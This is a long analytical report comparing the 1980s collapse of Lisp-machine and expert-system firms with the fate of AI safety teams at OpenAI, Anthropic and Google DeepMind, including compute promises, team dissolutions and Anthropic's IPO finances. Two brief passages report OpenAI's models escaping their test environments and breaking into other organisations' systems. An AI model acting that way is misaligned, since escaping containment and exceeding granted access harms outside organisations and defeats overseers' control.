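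After the bankruptcy, a successor called Symbolics Technology continued to support and upgrade Genera. With the emulator, Genera no longer needed Symbolics to make chips, but it depended on another company's chip, the Alpha. Weinreb points out that Symbolics had again picked the wrong partner, because Compaq and Hewlett-Packard later discontinued the Alpha. Genera would then need another port to run on current hardware.

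### What LMI left behind

LMI was working on a much faster Lisp machine, the K-machine, when it ran out of money. *K Technical Manual* (Rauen, 2006) describes the design. Rauen wrote the manual for GigaMos, LMI's short-lived buyer, so the 2006 date must come from a later edition of the file.

The K-machine's processor filled one circuit board and its memory filled another. A single 64-bit instruction could do arithmetic, check data types and handle part of a function call at once. The processor's 4,096 registers, arranged in 256 sets of 16, could hold the data for many nested function calls. A clock cycle took 80 nanoseconds, which allowed at most 12.5 million instructions a second.

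The boards worked, and GigaMos used them internally. Guy Montpetit, who owned GigaMos, also owned the chip-design firm SilicArt, and the two companies were designing a version on chips. To save space, the designers cut the register sets from 256 to 64 and left out the circuits for floating-point arithmetic. GigaMos apparently never finished the chips or sold the boards.

LMI's software for its existing customers was also in trouble. In May 1987, a few weeks after the bankruptcy filing, an LMI manager told the field engineers in a memo that work on the next release would have to "fund itself" for the time being. *Funding Plan for 3.0 Software Upgrade Options* (Corbett, 1987) offered a plan for the customers who wanted the upgrade most, presumably in return for payment.

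Tech Monitor reported that GigaMos would offer jobs to most of LMI's staff. GigaMos later failed to pay its employees, so anyone who accepted may have lost two jobs in a few years.

The technology was then hard to revive because it was unclear who owned it. Seagraves had heard that the receivers, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, found no buyer, and he did not know what became of the rights. His correspondent thought the authorities had seized the assets, and suggested four governments in Canada and the United States as possible owners. If two enthusiasts could not identify the owner after thirty years, a company that wanted a licence would probably have had trouble too.

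Volunteers have revived some of LMI's software. Their project, LM-3, maintains the original MIT Lisp machine system and a simulator to run it on. Since November 2024, its releases have included changes from System 130, a version of the software from LMI and GigaMos.

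## What has happened to safety teams inside AI companies

People who leave AI safety teams often explain why in public, so their careers are easier to follow than those of the engineers Symbolics laid off. The best-documented company is OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2026, while growing fast and raising large sums, it broke up three teams that worked on safety or on preparing for advanced AI. OpenAI and its former staff disagree about how much the breakups mattered and whether the company kept a promise to provide computing time.

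### What a safety team needs from its company

Safety teams typically test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse, and work on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend. Some of this work helps sales, because businesses want models that won't leak their data. Research on the dangers of future models usually brings in no revenue.

| What the team needs | What it is for | Who usually grants it |
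|---|---|---|
| Salaries and new positions | hiring and keeping researchers | the chief executive and the heads of research, within the company's budget |
| Computing time | training and testing models | research leaders, who divide chips between new models, experiments and customers |
| Access to unreleased models | finding dangers before customers do | the managers responsible for training and security |
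| A say in releases | delaying a model that looks unsafe | the chief executive, sometimes with a committee of the board |

An experiment by OpenAI researchers shows why computing time and access to models matter. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied whether people could supervise an AI more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. A model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, labelled the answers to language tasks, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. They also rewarded GPT-4 for keeping its confident answers when these differed from the labels. GPT-4 then typically performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 and far better than the weak model. Outsiders could not have run this experiment at the time because it required retraining OpenAI's best model.

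Safety staff usually advise on releases but don't decide them. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the power to delay a launch to a board committee led by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor. Anthropic adopted a policy in 2024 that left the decision to its chief executive and one other executive. Advice can also come too late to make a difference. OpenAI employees told the Washington Post in 2024 that they had about a week to test GPT-4o for severe dangers, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for staff.

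Computing time is probably the hardest of the four to get during a boom, because customers want the same chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a safety project that uses $10 million of computing costs the company about $21 million in sales if customers would otherwise have used the chips, but almost none if the chips would have sat idle.

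### Superalignment and the promise of a fifth

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had run the company's earlier alignment team. The team had four years to find a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that most of the earlier team had joined the new one.

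The company also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". People read this promise of compute, or computing capacity, in very different ways. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in the first year and its capacity doubled every year after that. Three readings of the promise would give the effort the following amounts.

| Year | OpenAI's capacity | A fifth of all capacity, every year | A fifth of the original capacity, every year | A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread over four years |
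|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 800 | 160 | 20 | 5 |
| Share of the four-year total | | 20% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the most generous reading, unless OpenAI had already contracted for most of its later capacity. The promise was still large by the standards of the time. On the middle reading, the team would have had a fifth of the company's computing in its first year, when it was still hiring. Leike called this "not a small amount".

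The team lasted a little over ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever joined OpenAI's outside directors in dismissing chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned within days and Sutskever lost his board seat, which left the team's most senior sponsor with little influence. Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations in mid-May 2024. The same week, OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the team and was moving its members into other research groups, which it said would help the company meet its safety goals.

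Leike gave a different account in posts on X. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing time. He also said safety had come second to "shiny products". A few days later Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it had promised.

OpenAI responded in a letter to US senators that summer. It said it had committed at least 20% of its computing to safety over several years, and had always meant this for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since AIwire quotes it as saying that OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI had promised the computing for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety. Safety work also includes stopping today's ChatGPT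 from explaining how to make a weapon, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway to sell the product.

The Superalignment team fairly clearly did not get a fifth of OpenAI's computing under any interpretation its members found natural. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name, without giving a percentage. Outsiders cannot judge whether the company as a whole used a fifth of its computing for safety, because OpenAI has not published the amounts or said what it counts as safety.

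Former employees may also have withheld criticism, so the silence of those who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content. Until then, under the company's exit agreements, departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company dropped it.

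### Where the Superalignment staff went

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks and said he would continue the same research, including work on weak supervisors and strong models. Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over the alignment work after Leike, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later for another new company, Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes. He later started an investment fund.

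These are the well-known names, but most of the team's members probably took other jobs at OpenAI, at least at first. The best estimate of the wider losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in the company. In August he told a Fortune reporter that about 30 people there had worked mainly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, and that about 16 of them were left. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his count depends on whose work he thought relevant. It also covers several teams, so it is a poor guide to how many of the Superalignment staff had left.

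After the team dissolved, Leike continued his work at a competitor, and OpenAI kept publishing alignment research. But nobody at OpenAI took over the deadline for the team's four-year plan.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. In an essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. He also wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI.

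Brundage said OpenAI was breaking up his team, moving its economic researchers under a new chief economist and the others to various teams. He said the company had offered him a good deal of support for his later work, and he did not describe the breakup as a punishment. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left OpenAI about a month after he did. She wrote that changes at the company and the loss of many people who had shaped its culture had unsettled her.

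Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had created a month earlier under Joshua Achiam, was one of the groups that was to take on some of the team's work. It lasted about sixteen months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the group's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". The company confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that it had reassigned the employees.

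Reports differ on what OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was for. Platformer says its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) says its job was to keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, which sounds more like technical research. Platformer's description fits the team's name and small size better. OpenAI also still had other teams working on alignment months after it disbanded this one, so the loss to safety research was smaller than some headlines suggested.

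More senior people left OpenAI that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Achiam had also left, roughly six months after becoming chief futurist.

They left during a wider change of management before an expected IPO. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy left at about the same time. An anonymous source told Axios that colleagues saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders, but the source was speaking about executives in general. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were going through a messy reorganisation. Around that time, the company's models were found to have escaped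 their closed test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

| OpenAI team | Period | What happened to the staff | What happened to the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | moved to other research groups; some left | Sutskever founded a company; Leike joined Anthropic |
| AGI Readiness | until October 2024 | economists moved to the chief economist, others to various teams | Brundage founded an institute for auditing AI |
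| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | all seven moved to other teams | Achiam became chief futurist, then left |

Two of the three teams ended when their leaders, Leike and Brundage, resigned. The leader of the third, Mission Alignment, got a new job in the company before the team ended. OpenAI could have replaced Leike and Brundage and kept their teams together, as companies usually do when a head of sales resigns. It chose not to, which suggests that the teams depended heavily on particular people.

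### Teams that grew or kept going

Moving safety researchers into other groups can help or hurt safety work. A researcher who works alongside the people training a model can catch problems early, while a separate team may have to ask for access and hear about decisions afterwards. But a separate team has a manager whose only job is safety and who can argue for its budget. If the researchers report to someone with a product to ship, that manager can easily postpone work on distant dangers. It is hard to tell which effect is larger at OpenAI without knowing what the reassigned researchers now do.

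OpenAI kept its Preparedness team, which tests models for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. The team has changed leaders several times since 2023. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head at $555,000 a year plus shares, and early in 2026 it hired someone from Anthropic for the job.

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has published clearer growth figures. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan reported that their team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, which compounds to about 90% in well under two years. Shah said the team's size could defensibly be put anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew the boundary. The team therefore probably had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023. These figures exclude people elsewhere at Google who work on the safety of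 current products.

Several of the people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic, but Anthropic has also had departures, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards. The State of AI recounts that he resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Such a resignation may reveal something about morale, but it doesn't show that the team shrank.

None of the three companies seems to publish a regular count of its safety staff or a safety budget. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), but that total is little help in estimating its safety staff because there is no agreed definition of safety work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as safety staff or as product staff. A company could double its safety headcount by changing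 the definition, or break up a safety team without reducing the number of people who do the work.

### Anthropic's losses and commitments

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 gives the best view of the money behind a safety team. Anthropic filed the required prospectus, called an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and amended it several times before the sale. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

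| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4,731 | loss of 1,667 |
| Second | 11,555 | profit of 974 |
| Third | 16,956 | loss of 567 |

The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

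Many headlines reported a much larger loss, Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The business generated $3.9 billion of cash in those six months, so the net loss makes its finances look far worse than they were.

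The commitments are a more serious risk. By early November, Anthropic had signed leases and purchase contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and the buildings and equipment it needs. Earlier, Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts described in the October filing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion. They probably counted different sets of contracts, and Anthropic also kept signing new ones.

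Rijo says the payments stretch over about two decades. Equal annual payments would be $45 billion, or two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the real payments will be uneven. In a downturn, the amount Anthropic could cancel would matter most. According to Tully, 70% of the $630 billion was non-cancellable, so the company owed at least $441 billion whether it used the computers or not.

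Against this, Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments by Tully's count, or $131 billion by Mowshowitz's. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale raised $81.3 billion. Together, the existing funds and the sale proceeds come to a little over $200 billion, less than half of the non-cancellable amount. Anthropic can therefore survive a bad year or two, but it needs very large revenue for a long time.

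Anthropic's revenue also depends heavily on a few sources. Nolan reports that five customers provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. At the third-quarter rate, that is $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year, so enforcing the policies means losing substantial revenue.

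Safety staff cost little compared with these sums. If Anthropic employed 500 of them at an average cost of $1 million each, they would cost $500 million a year, about 0.7% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Dismissing all of them would barely help the company meet its commitments. Their computing time could cost more than employing them, but if Anthropic has to pay for the computers anyway, taking that time away from safety researchers helps its finances only if a customer wants to buy it.

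### What the filing says about safety and shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (November 17, 2026) states the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status lets directors spend money on safety that shareholders would rather keep, but it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount.

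A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold the company to its purpose. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's results. The filing says that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, but its control is weaker than that sounds. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains how the seven seats work:

- the trust alone elects three directors;
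- the other shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes;
- the trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to agree.

In a dispute between the trust and the founders, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven votes. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot determine management's everyday decisions, such as how many researchers to hire and how many chips they get.

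So the founders matter more than the trust, at least while they stay. They have a majority of the ordinary votes, so outside investors cannot replace the management for spending too much on safety. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares.

Employees have some leverage too. The filing warns that many joined because of Anthropic's safety mission, and that morale could suffer and people could leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that anyone expects it to happen. But the risk of losing staff gives managers a business reason to keep safety employees. Mowshowitz, who generally takes the dangers of AI very seriously, thinks the filing plays down both those dangers and how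 much Anthropic is willing to pay to reduce them, to look more like a normal company to investors.

Anthropic's safety policy imposes extra safety requirements once the company reaches a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. On November 2 the company wrote that it might "imminently" reach this threshold. In an amendment on November 10, it said it had, based on what it expected from future models. This gave its safety staff more to do just as the company took on public shareholders.

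### Falling share prices at the end of 2026

Investors had become nervous about AI by the time Anthropic sold its shares. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315. That was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported worries about how companies would finance AI, what they would earn from it, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

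Chip makers did worse. Their main index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After falling again on December 4, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, slightly lower than a month earlier.

Anthropic could still raise money. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. That implies an offer price of about $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors were evidently valuing AI companies lower as a group but were still willing to buy shares in the strongest ones. For a safety team, the employer's own ability to raise money matters more than how share indexes are doing.

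OpenAI reorganised under much better financial conditions. It broke up its AGI Readiness team about three weeks after raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, so it could easily have afforded to keep the team. The team's end had more to do with Brundage's resignation and the managers' priorities than with a need to save money.

The cost-cutting at technology companies in 2022 and 2023 was the closest thing to a test of how safety teams fare in hard times. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, when its new owner, Elon Musk, cut about half of the workforce. Microsoft had already reduced its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven in a reorganisation, and it dismissed the rest in March 2023 as part of 10,000 layoffs. Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to teams building AI products.

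These teams worked mainly on problems such as bias in current products, so what happened to them is only a rough guide to what would happen to people who study the dangers of advanced models. Microsoft also kept other staff for similar work. In May 2023, two months after the dismissals, it counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, only about a third of them full time. A year later it counted over 400. Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have so far worked only for employers whose revenue was growing, and have not yet been through a serious downturn.

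## Which causes of the 1980s collapse apply to safety teams

The AI groups of the 1980s are one of the few guides to how today's safety teams would fare in a downturn. Safety teams most resemble the in-house groups, which often suffered when a sponsor left or the company's priorities changed. The vendors' problems, such as unprofitable consulting and competition from cheap workstations, apply much less directly.

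### The six causes compared

Symbolics and LMI lost customers to cheaper workstations. The most likely cheaper substitute for a safety researcher is an AI model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and a model that can do this can probably write and run safety tests too. But cheaper work doesn't always mean fewer jobs. If AI cuts the cost of a test to a tenth, a company that runs five times as many tests spends half as much on them, while one that runs 20 times as many spends twice as much. It is also harder to check whether a model judges other models reliably than it was to compare two computers, because a customer could time the same Lisp program on both. People who run routine tests are probably more at risk than people who design new ones.

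Symbolics also had leases it could not get out of, so it cut staff. AI companies have a similar commitment in their computing contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, and many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice.

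Anthropic has much more cash to absorb losses than Symbolics had. By Mowshowitz's count, it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, while Symbolics' cash in early 1988 was less than half of what it had lost in fiscal 1987. Dismissing safety staff would save very little, but that might not protect them, because a company in a hurry may cut every department by the same percentage. Computing time could become easier to get than during the boom, because departing customers would leave chips idle.

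Teknowledge and IntelliCorp spent much of their engineers' time on consulting, which brought in little profit. A safety team has no customers to bill, but testing models for product managers can take up its time in the same way. Suppose a team of 20 has 240 person-months a year and each release takes 12. Ten releases a year leave half the team's time for research, and 15 leave a quarter. Unlike consulting, which threatened the vendors' existence, testing probably makes a safety team more secure because product managers need the results, but the team's long-term research suffers.

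Safety teams depend on a single payer more than the vendors did. Carnegie Group got 40% of its revenue from defense work, while a safety team typically gets all of its money, and its access to unreleased models, from its employer. A vendor that lost a large customer could look for another, but a safety team would have to leave the company to find another funder, though its members can find other jobs as long as competitors are hiring.

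Losing a sponsor has already ended safety teams, even during a boom. OpenAI broke up two when their leaders resigned. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company merged safety with research under a new vice president when Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the same month, but OpenAI says the team still exists. But a group can outlast its sponsor. Schlumberger's AI research continued for 18 years after Jean Riboud died, perhaps because its first expert system was already in commercial use by then.

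Gill found that companies often stopped using expert systems because they had lost the developers or handled maintenance badly. Safety tests need constant upkeep too, because a new model may have abilities that the old tests cannot detect. Neglect is also harder to notice in safety tests, because a test that no longer detects anything gives reassuring results, while XCON's programmers could see that something was wrong when the system went into a loop.

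The following signs would suggest that a cause had begun to threaten a team. Most of them are visible only inside the company.

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Cheaper substitute | the company runs more safety tests but leaves safety posts empty |
| Fixed commitments | hiring stops while payments for computing keep rising |
| Service work | the team spends a growing share of its time on upcoming releases |
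| One payer | a single manager can cancel the whole budget |
| Loss of a sponsor | the team's leader leaves and the company names no successor |
| Work that only its authors can maintain | nobody updates a test after the person who wrote it leaves |

### Do law, customers and reputation protect safety teams?

Companies expected their AI groups in the 1980s to earn or save money, while a safety team is mostly a cost. Its leaders therefore don't have to answer for poor sales, but they also can't cite sales figures to defend the team.

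AI companies are also far larger now. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 80 times Phillips's figure for the whole AI industry in 1990, or roughly 30 times after adjusting for inflation.

There is a good argument that these companies need to keep doing safety work. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks failures of AI agents could bring legal liability, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust, and considers safety central to Anthropic's brand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic has told investors its technology could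 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After that warning, the company would have trouble explaining why it had dismissed the people who work on those risks.

Safety research can also improve the product. Partly for safety reasons, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train models on people's ratings of their behaviour. This method later helped turn language models into usable chatbots.

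Sceptics can reply that these pressures protect only the work that sales or the law require. A company can meet a legal duty to test its current model without paying anyone to study how to control a much stronger one. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team but kept hundreds of other people working on responsible AI. Some statistical evidence also supports this view. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) linked 800,000 publications by American public companies from 1980 to 2015 to the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it. The study covers corporate science in general, but it suggests that companies are most likely to cut research they don't use in their own products.

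The sceptics seem mostly right, though work can shift from one of the two kinds to the other. Researchers began training on human ratings before any commercial product used it. Containing OpenAI's models was no longer a distant problem once they had broken out of their test environments. Research can take years, so a company that waits until customers demand it may start too late.

### How companies cut research in a downturn

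*Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) studied 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms without credit constraints tended to spend more on research and development in bad times. Firms that had trouble borrowing cut this spending sharply in recessions and did not raise it in proportion when business recovered. The difference appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets that a lender could take as security.

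A safety budget that followed the second pattern would shrink with each business cycle. For example, a $100 million budget that fell by 30% in each recession and rose by 20% in each recovery would be $84 million after one cycle and about $71 million after two.

AI companies rely heavily on outside finance, so this could happen to them if investors stopped providing it. Anthropic's successful share sale in November 2026 suggests its research is in little danger at the moment. But Berman and colleagues looked at total R&D, and a company could protect that total while moving money from safety research to new models.

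Cuts can also reduce output by more than they reduce spending. Ornaghi and Cassi's *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* cites a study of 65 drug company mergers, after which R&D spending fell by about 20% and patents by 30%.

### What happens to researchers when a laboratory closes

Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024), in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, used patents to follow about 12,000 American inventors whose employers went bankrupt between 1980 and 2015. Those who kept patenting were 3% to 4% less productive in the ten years after the bankruptcy than in the ten years before. Compared with inventors who had worked without colleagues, those who had written all their patents with colleagues had a further 6% fall in patents and a further 10% fall in citations per patent. About two-thirds of the inventors were still active two years after the bankruptcy, but the share was 12 percentage points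 lower among those who had worked only in teams.

Inventors who worked in teams lost output after a bankruptcy partly because their teams broke up. In the year of the bankruptcy and the year after, an inventor's chance of still working with at least three-quarters of the old team fell by about 20 percentage points, or a third. When the company was liquidated, team inventors lost about twice the average amount of output. When another industrial company bought it, they did no worse than inventors who worked alone.

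Firms don't go bankrupt at random, so some of the decline may have other causes. Baghai and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing inventors from the same bankrupt firm. Safety research is mostly teamwork, so the results for team inventors are more relevant. They suggest that a closure would do real damage, but that the researchers would keep most of their skill.

Using European patents, Ornaghi and Cassi found larger losses after acquisitions of drug companies. An acquisition raised the share of inventors who stopped patenting by 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points, and the share who left for other laboratories by 12.2 to 18.9 points. Inventors who moved produced about 30% fewer patents than similar inventors at companies that had not merged. Those who stayed each produced almost one fewer patent, though output fell very little for people who worked with the buyer's staff.

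The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a buyer may rescue a team that bankruptcy would have scattered but disrupt one that was doing well. The result for inventors who stayed also suggests that OpenAI's practice of moving safety staff into other groups may do little harm to their output if they collaborate with their new colleagues. But the inventors who collaborated may have been more adaptable to begin with.

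Researchers who leave a company also lose their tools. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines about 100 fires, floods and other mishaps at research institutions in Europe and North America. It compares 244 laboratory heads who lost equipment or materials with 244 similar scientists who did not. The affected scientists published 16% less and showed no sign of recovery after 20 years.

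The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had made themselves. After a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, one scientist said the genetic strains it destroyed had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. Some scientists in older laboratories recovered by changing the direction of their research.

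A safety researcher who changes employers can rent new chips, but usually has to leave behind tests, data and software built around the old employer's models. NASA built an imitation of ART in two months, which suggests that software is quicker to replace than a genetic strain, so a permanent 16% loss is probably too pessimistic an estimate for most safety work. However, records of how a company's models behaved during training may be impossible to replace.

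### Measures that could preserve the work

Publishing, writing portable code and training successors can preserve a team's research even if the team disappears. Budget commitments, extra sponsors and plans to move together are meant to save the team itself, which is harder.

Publication let other people continue work on active contours and NASA's CLIPS after the original projects ended. But competitors can also use published research, and if Arora and colleagues are right, a company may then fund less of it. This matters less for methods that a company wants its competitors to adopt because an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as a test that explains how to make a weapon.

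Researchers also need the company's permission to publish, because employment contracts normally give it the rights to their work and forbid them to reveal its secrets. Disputes with the company can end in dismissal. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the three for a "breach of trust", and that they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), they say the dismissals will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. A team that wants to publish should agree on rules with the company in advance, such as giving it 30 days to object to a paper and requiring it to explain any objection.

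Research also lasts longer if it works on models other than the employer's. Smith and colleagues describe a window system that Eric Schoen and his colleagues at Schlumberger wrote in Lisp, which could run on two different graphics systems. A colleague translated Schoen's code for running several tasks at once into C, and Schlumberger was still using a version of it in the 1990s. Symbolics' Genera, by contrast, ran for years only on the company's own processors. A safety team could try its methods on models that anyone can download. This takes extra engineering, and these models may be too weak to show the behaviour the team wants to study. OpenAI's experiment with weak supervisors, for example, depended on GPT-4.

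Documentation helps successors, but DEC found that it also had to train them, which cost about a year's pay per person. Training a second person can greatly reduce the risk of losing expertise. If everyone has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 36% chance that the only person who understands a tool will leave within two years. If two people understand it, the chance that both will leave is 13%. The second person helps less if the two are likely to leave together, as safety staff sometimes do.

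A written budget commitment should be clearer than OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power. It could set the number of safety posts and hours of chip time for each quarter, and name a board committee to check them. The company would lose some freedom to respond to a crisis, and managers could still meet the target by relabelling product work as safety. Staff may have little power to enforce such a promise. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees get a special class of share that carries votes only on limited matters.

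A team with several sponsors depends less on any one manager. American Express, for example, made two business units share the cost of an AI project with a central fund. A safety team could get money from the research, security and product departments. But each sponsor will want something in return, probably soon, and sponsors may want different things, as Carnegie Group's shareholders did. Foundations and governments may be more patient, but a company might not let people they fund see its unreleased models.

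Finally, a team can plan to move together, as the PICON group did when it left LMI to found Gensym. Baghai and colleagues found that, of all pairs of inventors from the same bankrupt firm who both kept patenting, only 1% went to the same new employer. But most of these pairs had never worked together, and close collaborators were much more likely to stay together.

Contracts can make it harder for a team to leave and work elsewhere. Team inventors lost more output in states that strongly enforced non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining competitors. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce them, but people who leave still have to keep secrets and may lose shares they have not yet earned. An employer might also treat a team's plan to leave as disloyal. The public could be harmed most, because the company might go on building models without the people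 who best understood their dangers.

### A 20-person team and a 30% cut

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year and has to cut $3 billion. Half of its spending is on computing contracts that it cannot cancel, so it has to cut the other $5 billion by 60%. Its safety team has 20 people, who cost $1 million each. Eight test models before release, and 12 do long-term research. Every department cuts its budget by 60% but dismisses testers last, because the company cannot launch products without them. Ignoring severance pay, the safety team loses all 12 researchers.

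In the first arrangement, the head of research pays for the whole team. In the second, product departments pay for the eight testers, a written commitment guarantees eight of the research posts, and the head of research pays for the other four.

| | Before the cut | One budget | Divided budget with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Long-term researchers | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Whole team | 20 | 8 | 17 |
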